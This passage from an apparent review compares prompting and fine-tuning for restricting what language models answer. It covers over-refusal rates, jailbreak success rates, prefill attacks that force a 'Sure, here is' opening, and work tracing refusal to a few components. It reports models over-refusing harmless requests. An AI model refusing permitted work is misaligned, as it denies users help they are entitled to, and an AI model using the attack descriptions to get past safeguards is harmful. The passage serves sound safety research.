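The accumulated push from the harmful examples was closer to the gradient for refusing x than to the gradient for answering it, so each step tended to raise m. The method they propose, GOAL, finds the few main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the update for each borderline example:

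g̃ = g − Pg

Here g is the gradient from training on the helpful answer, and P projects it onto the main harmful directions. GOAL also trains the model to keep the two kinds of request apart in its representations. It beat the next best method by up to 14.03% on over-refusal and 1.20% on safety. These are relative gains, so a rise from 70% to 80% of borderline requests answered would be a gain of about 14%.

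The projection stops borderline examples from adding to the push towards refusal, but it doesn't change the gradients from harmful examples, so those gradients may still push the model towards refusing borderline requests. The plots are also weaker evidence than the gradients, because two groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be easy to separate in the thousands of dimensions the model uses.

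### Comparing training objectives

The choice of objective also affects how far refusals spread. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with SFT, with SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and with ORPO. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss, raising the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and needs no reference model. The researchers tested the models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of safe prompts refused:

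| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

After plain SFT, at least 35% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, and the models refused between 36% and 62% of safe prompts. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in every model, and almost eliminated it in Gemma, but did little against these attacks. It helped more against a second set, StrongREJECT, reducing the success rate of attacks on Llama from 34.3% after plain SFT to 6.7%. ORPO blocked the most WildJailbreak attacks on all three models.

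Nguyen and colleagues' comparison is only partly controlled, although they say they held the training data fixed. Both forms of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 requests from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs, so the researchers trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails. Its advantage may therefore come from the data as much as from the objective. The reasoning examples also contained extra information, since GPT-4o had written out why each request was safe or harmful. Llama did worse on general knowledge after ORPO, answering 28.5% of 200 exam questions correctly, compared with 35.5% after SFT.

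The over-refusal rates come from phrase matching, and the researchers found their refusal labels somewhat unstable. When they ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma twice with identical settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. This variation is too small to explain the gap between 36.0% and 0.8%, but it could explain smaller gaps, such as the 4.4 points between Gemma's SFT and ORPO versions.

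*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) reported that safety generalised least well with ORPO, so ORPO's lead may not hold elsewhere. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found support for ORPO on a different question, how much safety a model loses when developers train it on harmless tasks. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B with six objectives on four subjects, including school maths. After the most training, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO, and the success rate had risen most steeply with SFT and DPO. However, averaged over all amounts of training, SFT's rate on maths was only 8.5%, the second lowest of the six after ORPO's 6.8%. On the other three subjects, the differences were within the margin of error. The rejected responses for ORPO and DPO also included unsafe ones, which gave those methods safety information that SFT didn't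 have.

### Beyond the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper, found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. An attacker who could force a model to begin with "Sure, here is" often got the rest of a harmful answer. The paper's remedy was to train on responses that begin by complying and then refuse. For the billing assistant, a target response might be "Dear Hiring Manager, I am sorry, but I can only help with billing."

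Xue and colleagues tried this remedy on Llama 2 7B Chat. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the model completed 47.6% of SORRY-Bench requests before the training and 18.2% after it. But with general instructions as the answered examples, the share of school maths questions it refused rose from 0.2% to 51.2%. With matched examples, the model completed 25.1% of the harmful requests and refused 1.0% of the maths questions. Teaching a model to refuse later in a response therefore doesn't prevent over-refusal, and the choice of answered examples matters here too.

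Researchers have more recently looked for the parts of the network that produce a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues cite one 2026 study that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and another that bypassed it by changing a single neuron. In their own experiments, they gave a model a harmful request, replaced its activations in one part of the network at a time with those from a harmless request, and measured how its tendency to refuse changed. The late layers mattered most under every training method. After SFT, one attention head had the largest effect in Llama, whereas after ORPO the effects were spread over many feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

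So a restriction can depend on a few components as well as on a few tokens, and both the training method and the model affect how concentrated it is. The evidence on individual components is less reliable. When the researchers resampled their 256 pairs of prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components after SFT correlated at only 0.45 with the original, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning.

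### Training a prompt into the weights

A developer who already has a good prompt can use it to create the training data. In context distillation, which Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the aim is for the model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. With c as the prompt and θ₀ as the original weights, training minimises

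D_KL( p(y | c, x; θ₀) ‖ p(y | x; θ) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of response probabilities are identical. A simple version is to run the billing assistant with its full page of rules, save the responses, and use them for SFT with the rules left out. The company then no longer pays to send the rules with every request. But if the prompted assistant wrongly declines questions about roaming, the trained one will learn to decline them too, unless someone removes those responses before training.

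Later versions distil reasoning along with the answers. In *Deliberative Alignment*, a 2024 paper, OpenAI generated responses in which the model reasons through written safety rules, then trained the model on them with the rules removed from the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* that such training encourages models to match requests to memorised rules. One such model, asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", connected the question with a rule on harassment and declined to answer.

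Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL) keeps 107 safety rules in a document outside the model's weights and trains the model to decide when to look them up and how to apply them. In the first stage of training, the model imitates about 3,500 examples, some with a rule lookup and some without. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards safe responses to harmful requests and helpful responses to harmless ones.

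During the second stage, models tended to consult the rules more and more, so the researchers gave extra weight to whichever choice was rarer, consulting the rules or not. Within a group of G responses to one request, a response whose choice appears N times gets a weight proportional to √(G/N), scaled so that the weights average 1. If six of eight responses consult the rules, each of those gets a weight of 0.85 and the other two get 1.46 each. A small penalty for looking up rules worked worse, because the model stopped consulting them for harmless requests altogether in under 50 steps.

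For Qwen3 8B, the averages over five safety tests and five over-refusal tests were as follows. The last column is a recalculation without OR-Bench, because the harmless training requests came from that dataset:

| Set-up | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | The same, without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Short safety reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% |
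| Access to the rules, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% | 10.5% |
| SFT on reasoning about rules (STAR-1-mix) | 84.7% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| ASCL, first stage | 97.2% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| ASCL, both stages | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

The short reminder did about as well as SFT on reasoning about rules, without any training. ASCL did better than either, with similar results for the 4B and 14B models. But much of its advantage on over-refusal disappears without OR-Bench, and it then refuses more harmless requests than the unprompted model. The safety scores may also be inflated, because Qwen3Guard both supplied the rewards during training and scored the final responses.

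The extra weighting contributed little to the refusal results. On the 4B model, standard reinforcement learning with the same rewards was slightly safer (99.1% against 98.9%) and refused fewer harmless requests (4.4% against 6.0%). The weighting improved general reasoning instead, raising the average score from 76.5% to 79.1%.

### Refusing on the basis of retrieved text

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline when it lacks the answer. R-tuning finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to respond "I don't know" to them. In-context fine-tuning places retrieved passages in the training prompts, so the model trains on the kind of text it will later receive. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 7B using short factual questions.

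In the hardest test, each question came with ten irrelevant passages. A refusal was correct if the model didn't know the answer without help, and an over-refusal if it did. The middle column follows from the other published rates. Accuracy counts correct answers and correct refusals together:

| Training | Known answers wrongly refused | Unknown answers correctly refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
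| None | 35.5% | about 37% | 29.0% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | about 76% | 45.7% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 27.0% | about 58% | 62.0% |
| In-context, mixed passages, always answering | 0% | 0% | 43.0% |

R-tuning made the model refuse more often, both on questions it could answer and on questions it couldn't. Its training prompts contained no passages, and when the test prompts had none, the model wrongly refused only 10.5% of the questions it could answer. Adding irrelevant text to the test prompts raised that rate more than sixfold. In-context fine-tuning with irrelevant passages reduced over-refusal and increased correct refusals, because its examples included questions that the model should answer from memory despite the passages. When every training example had an answer, the model never refused.

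The benefit depended on what the search returned. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, the untrained model was 86.3% accurate. R-tuning lowered this to 83.0%, and in-context fine-tuning with irrelevant passages lowered it to 78.7%, because that model had learned from examples in which the passages never helped.

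## Which method does better on the same task?

Only a few studies have compared a prompted model and a fine-tuned one on the same tests. Their results differ on which does better, and in several studies the better method changes from one test to the next.

### Keeping a model to permitted tasks

Yunis and colleagues at IBM carried out the broadest study of limits on subject matter. They took requests from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions, and grouped them into categories such as judging the sentiment of a review or summarising a news article. For each experiment, they chose some categories for the model to accept and others to reject, usually with 2,048 training requests for each group. They then tested the model on 256 new requests per category, including categories in neither group.

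The system prompt listed the accepted categories by name and included an instruction to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. The trained models also received this prompt. For SFT, the target response was the dataset's answer for requests in the accepted categories and the fixed refusal sentence for all others. DPO used the same two responses as a pair, with the answer marked as preferred for accepted requests and the refusal for rejected ones.

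These set-ups resemble those in *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should not comply. Yunis and colleagues cite that paper as finding that a model can still behave unsafely after SFT on refusals and that methods such as LoRA achieve a better balance. They used LoRA for every method that changed the model's weights.

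They also tried two methods that work on the model's activations. One is a probe, a small neural network trained to tell accepted requests from rejected ones, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system runs a request through the model, averages the activations at each layer, and passes them to the probe. The language model answers only the requests the probe accepts.

Circuit Breakers, a method first developed for harmful requests, does change the weights, but its objective concerns activations instead of words. Let h(q) be the activations for request q before training and h′(q) the activations during training. The method minimises

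L = α(t) × ‖h(q) − h′(q)‖² over accepted requests + β(t) × max(0, cos(h(q), h′(q))) over rejected requests

where α(t) and β(t) are weights that change as training proceeds. The α part keeps the model's handling of accepted requests as it was. The β part turns the activations for rejected requests until they are at right angles to the original ones, which stops the model from producing a sensible response.

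A model trained with Circuit Breakers produces broken output instead of declining politely. In one example, a model limited to sentiment analysis was asked to write a letter to the user's younger self. With only the system prompt, it wrote the letter. After Circuit Breakers training, it kept repeating the word "TV". The researchers counted such repetition as a refusal, along with any response that had a word like "cannot" or "sorry" in its first 30 characters. The telephone company would have to catch the broken output and replace it with a refusal before a customer saw it.

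When sentiment analysis was the only accepted task, Yunis and colleagues found the prompt insufficient on all three of their models, while several trained methods worked to varying degrees. Their most detailed figures are for Mistral 7B with several accepted tasks. In one setting, the model had to accept six categories, including sentiment analysis, summarisation and dialogue. It had to reject school maths and "program execution", which means working out the result of a described procedure:

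| Method | Accepted requests refused | Familiar off-topic requests refused | Unfamiliar off-topic requests refused | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 0.25 |
| SFT | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0.46 |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 0.25 |
| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 0.46 |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | – |

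The other setting swapped the two sides, so the model had to accept maths and program execution and reject the six other categories:

| Method | Accepted requests refused | Familiar off-topic requests refused | Unfamiliar off-topic requests refused | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 16% | 33% | 28% | 0.15 |
| SFT | 0% | 99% | 52% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 78% | 0.23 |
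| Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% | 0.14 |
| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% | 0.27 |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% | – |

SFT was far better than the prompt at refusing familiar off-topic requests, and it almost never refused a request it should have accepted. On unfamiliar requests, the prompt did better than SFT in the first setting (refusing 42% against 28%) but worse in the second (28% against 52%).

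The SFT model still had the system prompt, so the 28% suggests that training partly undid an instruction the model had been following. Every rejected example in that setting was maths or program execution. The model could lower its loss by learning to recognise those two kinds of request and relying less on the instruction for everything else. For the same reason, a billing assistant trained to decline only recipes and cover letters might answer a question about football.

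The evidence for this reversal is fairly thin, though. According to the study, only question answering and general requests were left as unfamiliar categories, and the gap between the two averages is about as large as their published spreads of 16 and 11 points. The prompted model was also more likely to refuse in general, since it refused 10% of the requests it should have accepted.

The answer scores overstate how well SFT does. They measure accuracy for two of the categories, but for the rest they measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The SFT model was trained on reference answers from the same datasets, so it learned their length and style. A prompted model could give a good answer in different words and score poorly.

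Circuit Breakers and the probe refused unfamiliar requests most often in both settings. Circuit Breakers had the same over-refusal rates as the prompt, 10% and 16%, because it is designed to leave the handling of accepted requests unchanged. Many of those over-refusals probably came from program execution, which the prompted model also refused often when it was the only accepted task. The prompt gave the model only the category's name, and "program execution" is a poor description of a request to reverse a list of words. The trained methods had an advantage over the prompt because they had up to 2,048 examples of what the name meant.

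### More varied refusals and combined methods

Yunis and colleagues increased the number of categories of rejected requests while keeping the total at 2,048 requests. With few categories, Circuit Breakers did relatively well and SFT struggled with unfamiliar requests, but SFT became much stronger as they added categories. They recommend starting with SFT or a probe unless varied rejection data is hard to get, partly because Circuit Breakers is difficult to tune. Small changes in the number of training steps could change its results greatly.

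Their own tables are less favourable to SFT. In the second setting, the rejected examples came from six categories, which is more variety than many developers would collect, yet SFT refused fewer unfamiliar requests than any other trained method. Variety seems to have helped, since SFT refused only 28% of unfamiliar requests when the rejected examples came from two categories. But the accepted tasks also changed between the settings, which may account for some of the difference.

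Applying Circuit Breakers after SFT was meant to combine the strengths of both methods, and in the first setting it largely did. The share of unfamiliar requests refused rose from 28% to 54% with no loss in answer score, though over-refusal rose from 1% to 7%. In the second setting, the combination over-refused more than either method alone. It refused 26% of the requests it should have accepted, which for the billing assistant would mean turning away about one in four genuine customers.

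The researchers also tried restricting a model to one task within a category, such as summarising news but no other text. Most trained methods managed this when the rejected examples included other kinds of summary. Without those examples, SFT and DPO did poorly at telling news summaries from other summaries, while Circuit Breakers and the probe still did well. A company that wants its assistant to discuss mobile bills but not broadband bills should therefore include broadband questions among the rejected examples in its training data.

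### Supportive refusals

Barmina and colleagues compared how often prompting and fine-tuning make a model refuse and how good the refusals are. Their PsychoSafe dataset contains 8,019 requests about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. The ideal response declines gently, offers a short self-help or calming step, points to professional help, and ends with encouragement.

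The comparison used Qwen 3.5 27B with and without fine-tuning, each time under two system prompts. The generic prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The detailed one explained the four parts of the response and gave a psychological strategy, helplines and examples for each subject. It also told the model to adapt its reply to the person and to answer educational questions normally.

Fine-tuning used 7,019 of the requests and no system prompt. The target responses came from 14 handwritten answers, each reused for many requests. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote a chain of reasoning to connect each request with its answer, and Qwen trained on both the reasoning and the answer.

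A language-model judge scored responses to 500 held-out requests on four criteria. The overall score puts all four on a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them. The researchers also ran SORRY-Bench, whose requests the model should refuse, and XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones:

| Measure | Original model, generic prompt | Original model, detailed prompt | Fine-tuned model, generic prompt | Fine-tuned model, detailed prompt |
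|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Uses a psychological strategy (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 | 3.78 |
| Refers the user to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Fits the user's situation (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| **Overall score** | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled | 13.2% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled | 25.4% | 19.0% | 0% | 0.1% |
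| XSTest safe prompts refused | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| XSTest unsafe prompts refused | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% | 26.5% |

The detailed prompt had the highest overall score, with each criterion weighted equally. The fine-tuned model refused slightly more often and almost always gave a referral, but its answers fitted the user's situation less well than the original model's did under the generic prompt. It often fell back on a general crisis message, and sometimes it mistook a victim or witness for the person planning the harm and urged them to reflect on their behaviour.

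That is roughly what to expect from 14 answers spread over 7,019 requests. The detailed prompt told the model to personalise its response, but the training data gave it little opportunity to learn how. The result is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. A fairer test might train the model on the responses it gave under the detailed prompt, so both methods taught the same behaviour.

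The ranking reverses on SORRY-Bench. After the researchers removed 37 requests that were also in the training data, 403 remained, and the fine-tuned model fulfilled none of them. The detailed prompt did no better than the generic one on the plain requests, but it cut the share fulfilled from 25.4% to 19.0% when the requests came in other forms, with large gains against attempts at persuasion.

On XSTest, the fine-tuned model refused fewer safe prompts, but the original model with the detailed prompt refused far more unsafe ones. The fine-tuned model, run with the generic prompt, refused 12 of the 250 safe prompts and 30 of the 200 unsafe prompts. The original model with the detailed prompt refused 60 of the safe prompts and 157 of the unsafe ones.

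It is odd that one model fulfilled no SORRY-Bench requests yet refused so few of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the model treated the XSTest prompts as outside its five subjects. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the SORRY-Bench result, because many of that benchmark's categories are unrelated to those subjects.

The two judges may account for part of the difference. SORRY-Bench counts any reply without substantial help as a refusal, including a general message about helplines. The XSTest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, classified each reply as either compliance or refusal, and it could have labelled some of those messages as compliance.

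If it did, the low over-refusal rate is unreliable too. The training set contained no requests that the model should answer, and training ran for about 8,800 steps. In Zbib and colleagues' study, a few steps of training on refusals alone made most of the models refuse nearly every harmless prompt. It would be surprising if similar data had made Qwen refuse fewer harmless prompts, although the added reasoning may have helped it tell them apart from harmful ones. The researchers checked a different judge against human ratings, so a small human check of the XSTest labels would be worth doing.

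A second model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, showed much the same pattern. After fine-tuning, it fulfilled almost no SORRY-Bench requests, but under the generic prompt it refused only 17.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

Each method lowered the 27B model's score on one of two tests of general ability. Without a system prompt, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 84.4% to 80.2%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, barely changed, from 63.8% to 64.1%. The paper's text describes this as a gain of 3 points, but the scores it reports differ by 0.3. With the detailed prompt, MMLU accuracy held steady at about 85%, but HellaSwag accuracy was 57.1%, down from 62.1% with the generic prompt.

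### Prompting against an existing safety-tuned model

A developer can also compare a prompted model with one that someone else has trained for safety. *Can We Prompt Our Way to Safety?*, a student experiment from Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, did this with two reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little safety training. RealSafe-R1-8B had been trained further to refuse harmful requests.

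The student wrote three system prompts: a minimal one of a few sentences, a list of eight principles, and thirty lines of detailed rules. Each model ran with no prompt, each prompt alone, and every combination of prompts, for a total of eight settings per model. Each run used 400 requests from OR-Bench (150 ordinary borderline, 50 hard borderline and 200 toxic) and 100 difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The student ran every setting three times with new samples.

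Every prompt greatly increased how often the DeepSeek model refused toxic requests. The best settings came within 5% of RealSafe's rate, with about half as many over-refusals on the hard borderline requests and a fifth to a tenth as many on the ordinary ones. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the hard requests, and changing its prompt barely changed its over-refusals.

The minimal prompt caused more over-refusals on DeepSeek than the longer prompts, perhaps because it told the model to refuse unsafe requests without explaining what counted as unsafe. There was no consistent difference between principles and rules. With only 50 hard requests per run, small differences between prompts could easily be noise, but a twofold difference between models is too large to be noise.

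The result may still have little to do with prompting and fine-tuning. The DeepSeek model was built on Qwen3 8B and RealSafe on Llama 3.1 8B, so they differed before the safety training began. The student acknowledges this. A DeepSeek model built on Llama 8B would have been a closer match, but the student was short of time and the service used for the tests offered the Qwen version. RealSafe is also just one example of safety training, and an unusually cautious one.

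The exam scores are even harder to interpret. The student limited how many tokens each model could produce, and DeepSeek often reached the limit before giving an answer. In one case it had worked out the right answer but was cut off just before stating it. RealSafe's higher scores may therefore reflect shorter reasoning rather than greater ability. If the same limit cut off replies to the OR-Bench requests, it could have affected the refusal rates too.

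The student also tried the prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts generally made these models refuse more requests, both toxic and harmless. The principles alone caused the fewest over-refusals on hard requests for GPT-4o and Claude, while the rules caused the fewest for Gemini. A prompt that works well on one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Refusing according to who is asking

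In some companies, the same request is permitted for one employee and forbidden for another. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of restriction on systems that turn questions into database queries. Each database had four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. The model received the user's role and permissions, and had to write a query if the user was allowed to see all the data the query needed, and otherwise reply "Access Denied". A program worked out the correct decision from the permissions, so there was no doubt about which requests the model should refuse.

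The researchers compared direct prompting, with and without examples, with a two-step method in which one prompt produces the query and another asks a model to check it against the user's permissions. They also fine-tuned two models with LoRA on roughly equal numbers of permitted and forbidden requests, using databases from a collection called Spider. They then tested these models on new questions and roles from Spider and on a second collection, BIRD, which has longer and more detailed permissions.

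Their main score combines precision P, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall R, the share of forbidden requests that the model refused:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Over-refusals lower P and missed refusals lower R, so a model needs to avoid both to score well:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | Mistral 7B, Spider | Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | Mistral 7B, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.713 | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.552 |
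| Direct prompt with examples | 0.724 | 0.327 | 0.647 | 0.467 |
| Two-step check | 0.871 | 0.874 | 0.839 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuning on Spider | 0.878 | 0.933 | 0.646 | 0.663 |

On Spider, fine-tuning did much better than a direct prompt. It beat the two-step check only slightly on Llama and more clearly on Mistral. On BIRD, the two-step check did far better than fine-tuning, and fine-tuned Llama did no better than the same model with a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuned Mistral still refused 81% of BIRD's forbidden requests, but about 44% of its refusals were wrong.

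The fine-tuned models may have scored lower on BIRD partly because they had learned to give the query or the refusal immediately, whereas the prompts told models to reason about the permissions first. When Klisura and colleagues removed the reasoning from two GPT-4o mini set-ups on Spider, the scores fell by 0.08 to 0.09. Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning might therefore have closed some of the gap.

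The two-step check also shows how much a comparison can depend on the way a developer arranges the prompts. Researchers who tried only the direct prompt would have concluded that Mistral needed fine-tuning. The telephone company could likewise use a second prompt to check whether each draft reply stays on the subject of billing, though this would require another model call.

*Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) also found large gains from fine-tuning on access rules. Its Qwen3 models fine-tuned with LoRA beat the original versions in nearly every category, especially when users lied or had malicious aims, but both fine-tuned models lost accuracy in the category involving supervisors.

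### Refusing requests based on a false premise

Fine-tuning did better in a medical study by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), *When helpfulness backfires*. They asked models for false information about drugs that have two names, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names, but GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests.

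Telling GPT-4o mini that it could refuse, and reminding it to recall the facts about the drugs first, raised its refusal rate to 62%. With the same two hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of requests. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests paired with responses that models had given with the hints, a form of context distillation. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%.

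The 62% and the 100% aren't directly comparable, because they come from tests on different sets of drugs. The fine-tuned models may also have become too cautious. When the researchers gave them 20 reasonable requests, GPT-4o mini answered 15 and Llama answered 12. They say fine-tuning did not lead to over-refusal, because the models mostly complied and explained themselves when they didn't. But explained refusals are still refusals, and refusing 25% or 40% of reasonable requests would be a serious problem for most products, although 20 requests are too few to measure either rate precisely.

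### Where the results agree and clash

In most of these comparisons, fine-tuning worked better than prompting at making a model refuse the kinds of request it had trained on. This held for off-topic tasks, database permissions and the harmful subjects in PsychoSafe, where the prompt had less room to improve. In Halloran's study of attacks through software tools, however, retrieved examples increased refusals more than DPO did for most models.

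The studies disagree more about harmless requests. SFT caused fewer over-refusals than the prompt in the IBM study, but RealSafe caused many more than a prompted model, and the medical models refused several reasonable requests. Differences in training data could explain much of this. Yunis and colleagues trained on equal numbers of requests to accept and to reject, while the medical training set contained only requests to refuse. PsychoSafe doesn't fit this explanation, because it also trained only on refusals but reported less over-refusal after training. However, that result depends on the doubtful XSTest labels.

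Results also differ on how much data fine-tuning needs. Yunis and colleagues found that most of their methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. In *Steering to Say No* (2026), models that take both images and text were fine-tuned on 200 examples and refused between 7.5% and 98% of out-of-scope questions, depending on the subject and the model. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it responds, did better in 41 of 48 settings. The amount of training data needed may vary widely with the restriction.

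How well prompting works depends heavily on the model. The same hints that brought GPT-4o to 94% on the drug requests brought GPT-4o mini only to 62%. The IBM study's conclusion that a system prompt is insufficient is based on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. In Lei and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 refused nearly all undisguised off-topic questions with only a system prompt. A developer using a model like that would need some other reason to pay for fine-tuning, such as disguised requests or the cost of sending a long prompt every time.

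## Do the restrictions hold on unfamiliar requests and in long conversations?

Most of the comparisons so far used single requests of kinds the developer had anticipated, but real customers are less predictable. One may ask the billing assistant for a best man's speech, a request that appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. Another may ask for a cover letter after thirty messages about a disputed charge, or insist that the company has just changed its policy on cover letters.

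In theory, prompting should do better on new kinds of request, and fine-tuning should do better in long conversations and under pressure. A written rule such as "only answer questions about billing" rules out a best man's speech as clearly as a cover letter, while a model trained on examples has to generalise from them. But a prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as a conversation grows, and a customer can add text that contradicts it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which affect every token it produces and which customers cannot edit. The experiments only partly support these predictions.

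### New kinds of request

The most careful comparison of how prompting and fine-tuning generalise concerns facts, not refusals. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. They invented the facts, mostly with nonsense words, so that the model could not have learned them in earlier training. The prompt contained the whole training set, or an eighth of it for the largest sets.

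| Training material | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities | Picking the name that fits a description, after seeing only the name first | Prompting nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten examples | Reversing the comparison | Prompting better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Drawing the conclusion | Prompting much better, fine-tuning above chance |
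| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | Reversals, deductions, and inferences about categories the articles barely mention | Prompting moderately better overall, with almost no advantage on the barely mentioned categories |

The celebrity test offered four names, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always chose names that had been answers in training, whatever the description. It had learned which answers to give but not when to give them, much like a model that refuses everything after training only on refusals.

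The researchers largely closed the gap by putting the training material in a model's prompt, having the model write out rephrasings and logical consequences, and adding these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than prompting. Prompting's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also depended on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse on some tests, including the deductions.

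Much of this doesn't apply directly to refusals. An assistant always sees the request before it refuses, so it never has to reverse what it learned. The test with barely mentioned categories is more similar. The model knew only which larger group something belonged to and had to infer the rest, much as the billing assistant must infer that a best man's speech is a writing task and therefore off limits. Prompting had almost no advantage on that test, but the categories were invented, whereas any capable model already knows that a speech is a piece of writing.

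Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on applying a made-up mathematical procedure, a task that is arguably closer to following a rule. Prompting did better with few examples, and fine-tuning improved as the number grew. Models performed about as well on combinations of steps missing from the examples as on familiar ones. None of these tests can detect whether a model applies a rule too broadly, which is a common problem when models learn to refuse.

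The evidence on refusals themselves is mixed. The model trained with SFT refused fewer unfamiliar requests than the prompted model in one of the IBM study's settings and more in the other. The fine-tuned PsychoSafe model did perfectly on one new test and poorly on another. A developer such as the telephone company could still use the remedy by asking a well-prompted model to work out what the billing rule implies for hundreds of kinds of request, then training on the results.

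### Rules that fade over many turns

Models follow a rule less reliably as a conversation goes on. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns and ran them on 11 models. The simulated users set rules about style or format, such as avoiding pronouns, and a judge checked every reply. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% when the user gave one rule at the start and by 38% when the user gave three. It fell by 63% when the rules arrived one at a time, partly because the last reply had to satisfy three rules and the first only one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% in the easier set-ups and up to 40% in the harder ones.

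When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level, even at turn 41. Models can therefore follow a recent rule late in a conversation, at least for a while. This suggests that developers should repeat the restriction as the conversation goes on.

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) simulated users who added, changed and withdrew formatting rules over four to eight turns. Without reminders or extra training, Llama 3.1 8B satisfied 88.7% of the current rules on the first turn and 65.3% on the eighth. The researchers compared supplying a correct list of the current rules at every turn with training the model to keep its own list and obey it.

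| Set-up | Current rules followed, familiar kinds | Current rules followed, some kinds new |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| Correct list repeated every turn | 89.0% | 87.7% |
| Trained model | 90.4% | 83.4% |

Repetition did about as well as training when the rules were of familiar kinds, and better when the test included new kinds. Supplying the correct list is unrealistic if users keep changing the rules, but a company with one fixed restriction can always supply it. When the untrained model was asked to write its own list, it followed only 58.7% of the rules, compared with 79.3% in ordinary chat, and its lists were almost never correct.

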